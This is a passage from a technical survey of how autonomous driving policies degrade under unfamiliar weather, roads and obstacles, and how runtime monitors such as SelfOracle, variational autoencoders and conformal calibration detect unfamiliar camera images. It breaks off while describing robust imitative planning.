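Mallak and Maalouf explain that VISTA re-projects real driving logs, but they do not state whether the night and winter scenes come from separate recordings or from edited images. All policies drove the same routes with the same seeds, so comparisons between policies are fair. Comparisons between conditions are weaker because urban and rural tests use different roads, and night and winter tests may do so too. Some of the drop in performance under a new condition could therefore come from harder roads.

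Averaged over the policies, moving from rural to urban roads reduced performance by about 31%, as did moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by 10%, and moderate rain reduced it by 7%. A policy trained in summer performed 10% worse in autumn and 15% worse in spring.

The type of network mattered as much as the conditions. Across all changed environments, a fully connected network, which links every pixel to every unit of its first layer, succeeded in 36.9% of episodes, and a convolutional network succeeded in 40.4%. A vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and learns how they relate, succeeded in 57.2%. Mallak and Maalouf also gave the transformer features from large networks that had been pretrained on general image collections and were kept frozen. Its success rate rose to 84.0% with DINO, 86.4% with CLIP and 88.5% with BLIP-2.

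| Policy | One factor changed | Two | Three | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% | about 7 ms |
| Vision transformer | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 17 ms |
| With DINO features | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% | about 40 ms |
| With CLIP features | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% | about 67 ms |
| With BLIP-2 features | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 2,355 ms |

At 30 frames a second, a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds, and only the two plain networks in the table process images that fast. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 33 metres while the BLIP-2 policy computed one command. Even that policy's 88.5% success rate is far from safe, because with episodes this short it means roughly one failure per minute of driving in unfamiliar conditions.

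Giving the transformer 16 consecutive frames instead of one lowered its overall success rate to 49.2%. That version completed only 61% of episodes even in its training conditions, so the drop may come from how it combined the frames rather than from how it responded to shift.

The losses are not additive. Urban roads and night each reduce performance by 31%, but together they reduce it by 28.6%. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting restores some of the edges that darkness hides. However, in their detailed results, the BLIP-2 policy succeeded in 60.6% of episodes on urban roads by day, 84.8% at night and 80.7% in the rain. Rain is unlikely to help a camera, so the dry daytime episodes may instead have used more difficult streets.

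Changing season and lighting together looked far worse, with a loss of 81% from spring days to summer nights. But that figure comes from the study's spring-trained policy, a plain vision transformer that had seen five recorded drives, so the policy's weakness may account for much of the loss. The same caution applies to the largest single-factor loss, 85% from autumn to spring, because the autumn-trained policy had learned from one recorded drive.

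Mallak and Maalouf also attribute a gain of 11.8 percentage points to increasing the training data from 5 drives to 14, but they compare five spring drives with fourteen summer ones. When both sets are summer drives, the gain is 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. The choice of training conditions had larger effects. With one factor changed, a transformer trained on five drives in winter snow succeeded in 98% of episodes, compared with 65% for one trained on five summer drives, although the two were about equal with two factors changed. Adding night driving to the BLIP-2 policy's training set raised its daytime success rate on urban roads from 60.6% to 70.1% and lowered its success rate in the original conditions by less than two points.

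### Familiar roads with unfamiliar obstacles

CARLA's standard tests reuse the obstacles and traffic situations that models meet in training, so a high score may reflect memorisation. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests for this with 100 pairs of short CARLA routes, 219 metres long on average. One route in each pair contains a standard situation or an empty road. The other has the same location, starting points and traffic but makes one change, such as replacing a crossing pedestrian with a deer or parking a car at an odd angle. None of the 17 types of change involves the weather.

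Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven models trained mainly by imitation, with three random seeds each. They also ran a rule-based driver with full access to the simulator's data to check that the new situations were solvable.

| Model | Input | Success, familiar route | Success, changed route | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | one camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
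| Orion | six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | one camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Rule-based driver | simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The learned models lost 22.8% of their success rate on average. *BLUE* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, gives the formula as 100 × (changed − familiar) / familiar. Measured this way, a model that already failed often on familiar routes can look robust. Orion has the smallest loss of the seven but succeeds less often on the changed routes than HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ or PlanT 2.0.

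Gerstenecker and colleagues broke down the loss for these four stronger models by type of change, using a score that combines success rate with CARLA's driving score. The loss was small when the models only had to ignore something, such as roadworks beside the road. It was 7% when they had to slow down for an unfamiliar object, 34% when they had to steer around one, and 54% when they needed behaviour that was rare in training, such as waiting at a blocked road.

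The 54% overstates the effect of unfamiliarity. In several of those pairs the familiar route is an empty road, so the changed route is also harder. The pairs with altered roadworks isolate unfamiliarity better. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 on the standard roadworks and 0 after the researchers removed the traffic cones, although it still received the exact position of the large warning sign that remained. TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0 when the sign was missing. Both models had apparently learned to change lanes in response to a marker, without learning that something solid was in the way.

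Extra sensors did not prevent this degradation. One test blocks the road with a wall, which usually has a photograph of a road printed on it. All four models scored close to 100 on the empty road and 0 at the wall, including TransFuser++, whose lidar measures distance regardless of the wall's appearance.

Some recorded failures were less serious than they sound. SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of runs when the signs had snow or stickers on them. SimLingo recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises.

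### Blur, noise and other simple corruptions

A test that needs fewer resources leaves the simulated world unchanged and alters each image before it reaches the policy. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) started with 38 such corruptions from the literature and kept 32 after removing those that made the scene invalid. They excluded generated weather images, for example, because the generator works only on images like those it was trained on. They set the highest of five intensities just below the point where they themselves could no longer understand the scene.

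The policy was DAVE-2, a convolutional network trained by imitation to control steering and throttle. Lambertenghi and colleagues trained one version in the Udacity simulator and another in Donkey Car. Each version drove ten roads at every intensity, and both completed all ten with clean images.

| Corruption | Success in Udacity | Success in Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 86% | 98% |
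| Defocus blur | 96% | 100% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 94% |
| Artificial fog | 54% | 90% |
| Artificial snow | 30% | 96% |
| Swapped or inverted colours | 24% | 82% |
| Higher contrast | 90% | 52% |

Blur and noise degraded driving modestly, while changes in colour and contrast could degrade it severely. Results differed so much between the Udacity and Donkey Car simulators that a ranking of these effects from one would be misleading for the other. Lambertenghi and colleagues think vehicle dynamics are the likely reason, since Udacity moves the car through wheel friction and Donkey Car uses a simpler model of motion. The two networks were also trained on different images, which could matter as much.

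The damage a corruption did to perception did not predict the damage it did to driving either. The same corruptions were tested on SegFormer, a separate network that labels every pixel as road, car and so on. Scattered bright and dark pixels cut the overlap between its labels and the correct ones from 0.66 to 0.41, yet DAVE-2 still completed 96% and 100% of its runs with that corruption. Artificial snow barely affected SegFormer but made most of DAVE-2's runs in Udacity fail. Because the two networks perform different tasks, the comparison shows only that results from one cannot substitute for results from the other.

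Lambertenghi and colleagues then used corrupted images for training, in a step much like DAgger. A new DAVE-2 model drove two extra Udacity roads with corrupted images, then trained for one pass on the actions a conventional controller would have taken. They tested the model before and after this training on other roads, in weather that the simulator renders itself. Success rose from 14% to 57% in fog, from 42% to 78% in rain and from 35% to 78% in snow. It also rose from 64% to 78% in clear weather, so some of the improvement probably came from training on more roads. A control model trained on the extra roads without corruption would have separated the two effects.

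The largest gain in the paper, from 5% to 85% under a dark sky, looks like a misprint. The same row lists seven failures before the extra training, which would be 50% if the total were 14 roads, the number that fits every other row.

### Measuring the distance between training and test images

A setting such as "fog at intensity three" is specific to one simulator. To compare shifts across simulators, researchers need to measure how far the test data lie from the training data.

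Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, compared image histograms, which record the share of pixels at each brightness level in each colour channel. If P(x) and Q(x) are the shares at level x in a training image and a new image, their three measures are:

- Histogram intersection, Σ min(P(x), Q(x)), which is 1 for identical histograms and 0 for histograms with no overlap.
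- Relative entropy, Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), which is 0 for identical histograms and changes if P and Q swap places.
- Bhattacharyya distance, −ln Σ √(P(x)Q(x)), which is also 0 for identical histograms but is symmetric.

Suppose an image has 20% dark, 50% medium and 30% bright pixels, and another has 10%, 30% and 60%. The intersection of their brightness histograms is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.7.

Sikar and Garcez brightened or darkened recorded frames from the Donkey Car simulator by up to 120 levels on a scale of 255. In an open-loop test, they compared the steering of networks trained on such frames with that of the simulator's own controller. Steering stayed usable up to a shift of about 40 levels and broke down between 40 and 80. They therefore proposed that a car should hand control to a person when a frame's intersection with a random training image is 0.40 or below, with equivalent limits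 of 0.60 for relative entropy and 0.30 for Bhattacharyya distance.

Their own figures show how rough the intersection limit is. Among the 20 image pairs they list, it rejects every shift of 80 levels, as intended, but it also rejects at least 14 of the 40 images shifted by only 40 levels, a shift they consider safe. This is partly because the training image is chosen at random, and two unaltered frames from the same track can overlap by as little as 0.61. A histogram also ignores where the pixels are, so a mirrored road has the same histogram as the original even though the correct steering is reversed.

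Distances can also compare whole collections of scenes. *DriveMind* (2025) trains an RL policy in one CARLA town, using a reward based partly on how closely a scene matches a description of good driving. It computes this part of the reward for 10,000 real dash-cam frames, converted to a view from above, and uses two distances to compare the scores with those from CARLA. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the average amount by which scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A small distance means that the reward responds similarly to real and simulated scenes, but the policy never drives on real roads.

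### Policies that receive no weather

Some policies are unaffected by rendered rain because their inputs do not include it. *PlanRL* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained an RL policy on privileged inputs, which the simulator supplies directly but a real car would have to infer from its sensors. The policy receives an overhead map showing the road, the route, traffic lights, and the position of every vehicle and pedestrian, along with six measurements such as speed and steering.

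NoCrash, one of the benchmarks Lim and colleagues used, normally varies the weather. They fixed the weather to a clear sunset because their policy's inputs are the same in any weather. In dense traffic, the policy completed 92% of routes in one town and 80% in another, and it had trained in both. These figures measure how the policy handles traffic and provide no evidence about weather, even though the weather varied at random during training. A camera-based policy that learned by imitating this one would still have to cope with rain itself.

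Privileged inputs protect only against changes in appearance. PlanT 2.0 receives exact object positions, but it still had the largest relative loss in Fail2Drive because the arrangement of the objects was new.

### Rain on the camera and rain on the road

Real rain blurs the image and makes the road slippery, but a simulator can easily reproduce the blur without the slipperiness. According to CARLA's reference, quoted in the documentation of Scenic, a language for describing test scenarios, the settings for rain and puddles affect only the colour camera. CARLA lists tools for changing tyre friction and vehicle physics separately from its weather settings.

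Yuan and colleagues and *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* both describe their CARLA weather as including slippery surfaces. CARLA's weather settings don't change road friction, so unless the researchers lowered it themselves, their policies were given images of wet roads but drove with dry-road grip. Mallak and Maalouf attribute their 7% loss in rain to the rain's effect on appearance, so the result is little evidence of how well a policy brakes or corners on a wet road.

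The loss of grip on a wet road can determine whether a car stops in time. Ignoring reaction time, a car at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 m/s². *VehDyn* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict driving video and vehicle motion, uses coefficients of 0.85 for dry asphalt, 0.70 for wet asphalt and 0.50 for wet stone. From 60 km/h, these give stopping distances of about 17, 20 and 28 metres. If a simulator shows rain but keeps the friction of dry asphalt, a policy that brakes 18 metres before an obstacle passes the test. With the friction of wet asphalt, the car would hit the obstacle at about 20 km/h.

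*muSync-GS* (2026), a method for generating driving video, compares several ways of linking rain's appearance to its effect on road friction. The test is braking from 60 km/h in rain of up to 50 millimetres an hour. When rain changes only the appearance, the stopping distance stays the same as on a dry road at every intensity. With one friction value for all rain, the distance jumps as soon as rain starts and then stays constant. With the full model, it increases gradually as the rain gets heavier.

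According to *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), the standards ISO 34502 and ISO 34503 treat weather, visibility and road surface condition as key elements of a test scenario. Research has concentrated on what the sensors receive. *SceneFactory* (2026) notes that comparatively few papers on bad weather consider changes in vehicle dynamics, and that the snow experiments of Aghdasian and colleagues lacked a physical model of friction. Its own simulator calculates grip from pavement texture and water depth, so heavier rain also reduces the vehicle's grip.

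## Detecting unfamiliar camera images

A monitor on the road has to detect changes such as fog from camera images, and engineers cannot train it on every condition it might meet. Most image monitors therefore learn only from normal driving and score each new frame by how poorly it fits the normal frames.

### How SelfOracle scores a frame

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, an early monitor of this kind that later researchers have used as a baseline. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. The code is too short to store every pixel, so the reconstruction depends on regularities in the training images, such as grey road below blue sky. The autoencoder should therefore distort images that lack those regularities.

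SelfOracle works in five steps:

1. The engineer records normal driving and trains the autoencoder to reproduce each frame.
2. For each training frame x and its reconstruction x′, the program computes the reconstruction error, e = Σ(x − x′)² / (W·H·C). This is the average squared difference over the image's width W, height H and C colour channels.
3. The program fits a gamma distribution to these errors. This is a skewed curve for positive numbers, and it suits a sum of squared pixel errors if each pixel's error is roughly normally distributed.
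4. The engineer chooses an acceptable false alarm rate ε, and the program sets the threshold θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε), where F is the cumulative gamma distribution. A share ε of normal frames should then score above θ.
5. As the car drives, the program averages the errors of the last few frames and raises an alarm when the average exceeds θ. Averaging keeps a single odd frame from triggering the fallback.

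In one example from Stocco and Calzana, the fitted curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives a mean error of 15/392, or about 0.038. The threshold is then about 0.056 for a false alarm rate of 5%, 0.065 for 1% and 0.076 for 0.1%. At the strictest of these settings, a frame raises an alarm only if its error is at least about twice the mean.

SelfOracle needs no access to the driving policy, so engineers can add it to any camera-based car. For the same reason, its score does not measure whether the policy can handle the frame.

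### The Udacity test

Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle with three imitation-learning policies, all of which could drive three Udacity tracks in normal conditions without a crash. They ran 72 simulations of two laps each. Some were in normal conditions, and the rest added a day-night cycle, one kind of weather (rain, snow or fog), or both. The intensity of the added conditions rose and fell over 60 seconds.

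They scored the detectors afterwards on the recorded images, so alarms did not affect how the cars drove. They divided the recordings into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. An alarm counted as correct if it came in a window that ended 50 frames, more than four seconds, before a car collided or left the road. Alarms in windows not followed by either event counted as false.

| Detector | Threshold set for | Misbehaviours predicted | False alarms, changed conditions | False alarms, normal driving | AUROC |
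|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 5% | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 0.92 |
| Variational autoencoder | 1% | 56% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 0.92 |
| Simple autoencoder | 5% | 72% | 10.6% | 5.2% | 0.91 |
| Simple autoencoder | 1% | 60% | 5.3% | 0.2% | 0.91 |
| Frame predictor (LSTM) | 5% | 10% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.92 |
| DeepRoad's input check | 5% | 33% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 0.80 |
| DeepRoad's input check | 1% | 21% | 6.3% | 4.0% | 0.80 |

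In the paper's results table, SelfOracle predicted 77% of misbehaviours at the 5% threshold, where 4.6% of normal windows raised a false alarm. At the 1% threshold, it predicted 56% of misbehaviours, and false alarms in normal driving fell to 0.2%. The table therefore does not support the paper's headline result that SelfOracle predicted 77% of misbehaviours up to six seconds ahead with 1% false alarms in normal driving.

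In changed conditions, only 28% of the alarms at the 5% threshold preceded a misbehaviour. Many of the others probably detected unfamiliar conditions correctly, since it was raining or dark, but the policy still drove without misbehaving.

An alarm six seconds before a crash in a snowstorm may be caused by the snow rather than by anything specific to the crash. When Stocco and Calzana moved the scored window further from the crash, up to 60 frames, performance hardly dropped. They suggest this may be because the weather built up gradually by design, so frames long before a crash already looked unusual.

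A detector with a good AUROC can still miss most misbehaviours if its threshold is too high. The frame predictor, which forecasts each image from the preceding ones, ranked windows about as well as the variational autoencoder but predicted only 10% of misbehaviours, because the threshold fitted to normal driving was far too high.

DeepRoad, better known for generating test images, also includes an input check. A pretrained image classifier extracts features of each frame's content and style, the program reduces them to three numbers, and the score is their distance from those of the nearest training images. It predicted fewer than half as many misbehaviours as SelfOracle at a similar false alarm rate. However, DeepRoad's code was not public, so Stocco and Calzana had to write their own version, and the method needs so much computation that they could use only 3,000 training images. The gamma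 curve also fits its scores badly, since a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 4% in normal driving.

### What a false alarm rate means in an hour of driving

At 20 frames a second, a car processes 72,000 frames an hour, so a false alarm rate of 0.001 per frame would produce about 72 false alarms an hour if frames were independent. In practice the false alarms would come in bursts, so a driver would notice fewer interruptions. Averaging over a few frames would not remove them, because a burst can last longer than the averaging window.

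To get one false alarm an hour, the engineer needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 72,000 frames. SelfOracle's training data contained about 41,500 frames from the central camera, so on average fewer than one of them should lie above the threshold for that rate. The engineer would have to rely on the far end of the gamma curve without data to check it.

A stricter threshold also reduces detections. Stocco and Calzana found that below a rate of 1%, false alarms and correct predictions both fell close to zero, which made the predictor useless. Even SelfOracle's setting that allows 72 false alarms an hour may therefore be too strict to catch much.

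Averaging over a few frames also works only for sudden changes. Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring over several time spans, because some shifts, such as plants growing around an agricultural robot, are too slow to detect from one moment to the next.

### Why a good decoder can hide an unfamiliar image

Training an autoencoder to reproduce familiar images well doesn't ensure that it will reproduce unfamiliar ones badly. A capable decoder can combine edges, shading and flat areas in ways absent from the training data. Images with little detail are especially easy to reproduce.

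This probably explains a pattern in the results of Mao, Jhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Enhanced Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Driving*. They applied SelfOracle to CARLA images, with clear noon as the normal condition, and measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Half the test images were outliers, so flagging every image would score 67. SelfOracle scored between 82 and 89 on rain, snow, random noise, and changes of brightness and contrast. On night, fog and three kinds of blur, which all remove detail from an image, it scored about 60, worse than flagging everything.

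Many later detectors use a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes z instead of a single code. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The expectation E[log p(x | z)] rewards accurate reconstruction. The KL divergence measures how far the code distribution q(z | x) is from a standard normal distribution p(z), and β sets its weight. A detector can therefore treat a frame as unfamiliar if its reconstruction is poor or its code distribution is unusual.

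Reconstruction works well in some tests. In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) trained a variational autoencoder on about 7,600 simulated images of a sunny highway. The autoencoder perfectly separated these images from those of foggy highways and city streets, with an AUROC of 1 for both. But the city scores were much closer to the sunny highway scores than the foggy ones were, so slightly harder city images might have overlapped with the sunny highway images. The experiment did not include a driving policy.

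In other cases, the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (Feng, Ng and Easwaran, 2021) describes a known case in which a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles fails to flag most photographs of house numbers. A model trained on one collection can miss images from a second, even when a model trained on the second easily flags images from the first. One explanation is that models assign simple images a high likelihood regardless of the training data. Feng and colleagues corrected the score using the typical complexity of the training images, which raised F1 for fog and darkness by up to 8%.

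The encoder can also obscure the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, trained a variational autoencoder on images from a small radio-controlled car in one building and tested it in another. The encoder mostly mapped images of the new hallways to codes that had also occurred in training, so the decoder turned them into plausible pictures of the old building. These pictures changed the colour of the floors but often kept the doors and obstacles. The likelihoods of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped considerably.

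A detector can monitor the codes directly, without using the decoder. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2021), setting β above 1 encourages different parts of the code to respond to different features, such as rain and brightness, so the detector can identify the likely cause of an alarm. In a CARLA example, a steering policy that learned by imitation hit a side wall when the rain was heavier than in training. Ramakrishna and colleagues point out that the car could switch to a controller that uses radar or lidar if the detector identified rain as the cause.

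This depends on choosing the right variables in the code. When Feng and colleagues trained an identical network on different data, a variable that had been among the most informative could no longer be one of them. Engineers would therefore have to repeat the selection each time they retrain the detector.

### Monitoring motion instead of appearance

Unfamiliar buildings on a new street can trigger many alarms when there is no danger. To reduce these alarms, Feng and colleagues apply a variational autoencoder to optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the image moves between frames. Distant scenery hardly moves, so it largely disappears from the optical flow, while a car cutting in produces a strong pattern. One encoder processes horizontal motion and another processes vertical motion, and the system raises an alarm when their codes are unusual.

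The detector transferred well between collections of driving video, with an average AUROC of 0.986 on data from the same collection as its training set and 0.980 on data from a different one. A compressed version took 58 milliseconds per detection (about 17 detections a second) on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

Optical flow assumes that a point keeps its brightness as it moves, which may not hold under glare or passing headlights. It also discards most of an object's appearance, so a deer crossing the road at a pedestrian's pace may produce a familiar pattern of motion even if the policy was never trained on deer. Feng and colleagues use their corrected reconstruction score for fog and darkness, so a car would need both detectors. They tested on recorded and simulated video, with no policy responding to the alarms.

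### Comparing a frame with stored examples

Another approach stores some of the training images and measures how much a new frame resembles them. *Interpretable Detection of Distribution Shifts in Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yang, Kaur and colleagues, 2022) calls the stored images memories. The program picks a training image at random as a memory, sets aside all others within a fixed distance of it, and repeats until every image is close to some memory. It then swaps memories to reduce the total distance between the training images and their nearest memories. The distance is based on structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and local patterns.

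Yang and colleagues tested this in CARLA with an emergency braking system. A network trained on labelled images estimated the distance to the vehicle ahead, and a controller trained by RL applied the brakes. Training covered daytime and light rain, with cars as the only obstacles. The program reduced 4,488 training images to 145 memories.

When the detector required five unfamiliar frames in a row, it flagged 72 of 74 runs in heavy rain and none of 26 normal runs. It also flagged all 27 runs at night and all 27 in fog. In another 27 runs the obstacle was a cyclist, and the car crashed every time because the distance estimates were wrong. The detector raised an alarm before every collision. With a smaller set of 36 memories, it missed two of the cyclists.

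These are strong detection results, but 26 normal runs are too few to estimate the false alarm rate well. None of the 26 produced a false alarm, but the true rate could still be as high as about 11% per run, and each run is only one approach to an obstacle.

The method takes longer to process each frame as the number of memories grows. A frame took about 6 milliseconds with 36 memories and 21 with 145. If the time keeps growing at this rate, roughly 350 memories would use up the 50 milliseconds between frames at 20 frames a second. A car that drives in many cities and seasons would probably need more, although Yang and colleagues describe a way to skip memories that cannot be close to the new frame. In return, the engineer gets an explanation for each alarm, because the program can highlight where the frame differs from its nearest memory. In one example, it highlighted the cyclist.

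The same method also works on lidar scans. It predicted 82% of a small physical racing car's crashes about ten time steps ahead, and 23% of its crash predictions were false. The car's steering controllers had been trained by RL in simulation, and the scans were unfamiliar because reflective surfaces made walls disappear from them.

### Calibrating the threshold by counting

Yang and colleagues chose their thresholds by trial. Conformal calibration is a more principled alternative that works with any unfamiliarity score, including reconstruction error. It also avoids SelfOracle's assumption that the scores follow a gamma curve. The engineer sets aside n normal frames that played no part in training and scores them. For a new frame with score s, the program computes

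p = (1 + number of set-aside frames scoring at least s) / (n + 1),

and raises an alarm when p is at or below ε. If 4 of 999 set-aside frames score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. That raises an alarm at ε = 1% but not at 0.1%.

If the new frame is drawn independently from the same distribution as the set-aside frames, the probability of a false alarm is at most ε. This bound holds for any score, even a useless one, because it limits only false alarms, not missed outliers.

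With n set-aside frames, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false alarm rate of 1 in 72,000 requires at least 71,999 of them. A shortage of data is therefore a problem here, as it is in the tail of the gamma curve. Consecutive frames from one drive are also far from independent, but a detector can combine their p-values with a method that tolerates dependence, such as comparing their harmonic mean with an adjusted threshold.

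A harmless change can also void the guarantee. If the engineer calibrated the detector in one town, clear-weather images from another town come from a different distribution, and the false alarm rate there could be far above ε.

### One-class classifiers and pretrained features

A one-class classifier learns a description of normal data without any examples of outliers. Ballout, Berta and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Input Monitoring of a Reinforcement Learning-Based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, compared three such methods on the input of an RL agent that parks a car in CARLA:

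- A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary that leaves out a chosen small share of the normal data.
- Local outlier factor compares how densely the data are packed around a new point with how densely they are packed around its neighbours.
- An isolation forest splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate a point from the rest. Outliers usually need few.

The outliers were inputs with pixel noise or Gaussian noise. The support vector machine performed best when noise appeared only in the final test, but local outlier factor did better when the validation data also contained outliers. The choice of detector therefore depends on whether engineers have examples of the outliers they expect, and results that rely on such examples may not hold for unexpected outliers.

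Testing with noise also covers only one kind of unfamiliar image. Random sensor noise was the easiest fault to detect in Mittag and colleagues' lunar lander benchmark. The parking monitors may rank differently on fog or an unfamiliar obstacle.

Detection depends as much on the features as on the classifier. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, extracted features with four large pretrained networks, including CLIP and DINO. They fitted several models of normal data, including a one-class support vector machine and a normalizing flow, a network that estimates probability density. The simplest score, which needs one comparison per frame, was the similarity between a new image's features and the average features of the training images.

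The pretrained features outperformed existing detection methods across 12 image collections covering new objects, new weather and combinations of the two. Rejecting the flagged images also improved the results of a separate network that labels each pixel, so the method tended to flag images on which perception made errors. Keser and colleagues say the method needs no outliers for training, but they use a few to set the threshold. Speed could be another obstacle, since DINO and CLIP features made Mallak and Maalouf's policies too slow to run at 30 frames a second.

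### Describing unfamiliar conditions in words

CLIP converts images and sentences into lists of numbers, and an image's list resembles that of a sentence that describes it. Hodge and colleagues mention a detector that needs no sentences. It groups the training images by their lists and flags any new image that belongs to no group.

Mao and colleagues compare camera images with written descriptions of normal or abnormal driving scenes. A driver could state, for example, that the car should expect a clear, bright and open road. The program measures how similar each image is to each description, averages these similarities over normal images, and flags a new image whose similarities are too far from the average. Like SelfOracle, it sets the threshold for this distance with a gamma distribution.

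Descriptions of abnormal scenes worked best, with an average F1 of 83.6 across ten kinds of outlier. Features from ResNet, an ordinary pretrained image network, scored 81.9, and SelfOracle scored 73.7. The lead over ResNet is weak evidence that the descriptions help, because Mao and colleagues compared 24 language-based versions on the same test, and this was the best of them.

In rain, the winning version scored 67.1, compared with 88.0 for SelfOracle. Flagging every image would score 67, so the sentences were almost no help in detecting rain. Mao and colleagues attribute this to using one set of sentences for all conditions, and suggest writing different sets for different scenes. That would help only with conditions somebody has thought to describe. This test also used images without a driving policy.

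### Visual novelty and danger

McAllister and colleagues argued that a monitor should ignore harmless changes, such as a different ceiling colour, and respond only to those that matter for the task. They tested the idea on the recordings from the radio-controlled car in the unfamiliar building. Each detector could call for human help, which the researchers assumed would always prevent a crash.

The table shows the percentage of crashes each method would have prevented if the car drove itself for a given share of the time. The bottom row shows the percentage that calling for help at random would have prevented.

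| Method | Autonomous 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image unfamiliarity alone | 23.6 | 13.3 | 7.6 |
| Collision predictor | 85.3 | 73.9 | 50.7 |
| Collision predictor and image unfamiliarity | 81.3 | 62.0 | 7.6 |
| Several collision predictors, with reconstructed images | 91.4 | 83.0 | 64.0 |
| Help at random | 50 | 30 | 10 |

Image unfamiliarity predicted collisions worse than chance, possibly because a plain wall fills the camera's view just before a car hits it, and plain surfaces are easy to reconstruct. Adding unfamiliarity to the collision predictor also made it worse.

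McAllister and colleagues proposed the best method, which uses the autoencoder to turn each unfamiliar image into several familiar-looking versions and then predicts the time to a collision from each. If the predictions disagree or the time is short, the car requests help. A new floor colour changes the reconstructions but usually not the predictions. Most of the method's advantage over measuring image unfamiliarity comes from predicting collisions, since the plain collision predictor already averted 85% of crashes at the lowest level of autonomy.

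The same gap appears with newer networks. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, examined LaneSegNet, a network that draws a lane map from camera images. They tried to predict which frames would have an average lane error above half a metre. A score for how unfamiliar the network's image features were predicted these frames with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68. A classifier trained on examples of such errors reached 0.75 using the same kind of image features, and a classifier that used only the finished lane map reached 0.83.

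They also examined VAD, a driving planner trained by imitation. The car's motion, the driving command and the planned path predicted when the planner's path would deviate greatly from the human driver's, with an AUROC of 0.92. The planner's internal features alone reached 0.87, and adding them to the other inputs did not clearly improve the prediction. These tests used recorded drives, and distance from the human path is a poor predictor of closed-loop driving performance.

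Advani and colleagues trained their classifiers on errors, which gives them an advantage over SelfOracle, but someone first had to collect and label those failures. The classifiers may also miss kinds of failure absent from the examples. Measuring unfamiliarity requires no such labels, which is the main argument for keeping it even though it is less closely linked to danger.

Neither Keser and colleagues nor Advani and colleagues let an alarm change how a car drove, so we cannot tell from their scores how many crashes a monitor would prevent. *AutoAgent0* (2026) places a monitor in the closed loop, but that monitor checks the planned path instead of the image's novelty. A rule-based verifier compares each proposed path with safety criteria, and if none passes, a recovery planner generates and revises alternatives. A harmless change of scenery need not make a path fail this check. However,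 a path into an obstacle that the perception system missed could still pass, and an image monitor might help in that case.

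## Detecting unfamiliarity from model disagreement and vehicle dynamics

Disagreement between several copies of a driving policy relates more directly to driving than the output of image monitors such as SelfOracle, which do not measure whether the policy can handle a frame. The gap between the vehicle's actual motion and the motion a model predicted also relates more directly to driving.

### Scoring a path under several models

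Suppose an engineer trains five copies of a policy on the same recordings, each from different random starting weights. On roads like those in the recordings, all five learn roughly the same steering, because training penalises anything else. If the recordings include no roundabouts, training never forces the copies to agree on how to drive one, so their outputs there tend to scatter. This scatter estimates epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that more training data could remove.

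Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, built a planner for CARLA on this idea and called it robust imitative planning. It is an early system, but it shows clearly how one set of models can both raise the alarm and choose a safer path. The models learned by imitating CARLA's autopilot, and they receive lidar scans instead of camera images. The planner works as follows:

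1. Each of K networks trains on its own random resample of the recordings. Network k learns a probability density q_k(y | x), which is high if the expert would be likely to drive path y in scene x.
2. On the road, the planner scores a candidate path under every network as log q_k(y | x).
3. It combines the K scores into one, adds a term that favours paths ending near the goal, and searches for the path with the best total.
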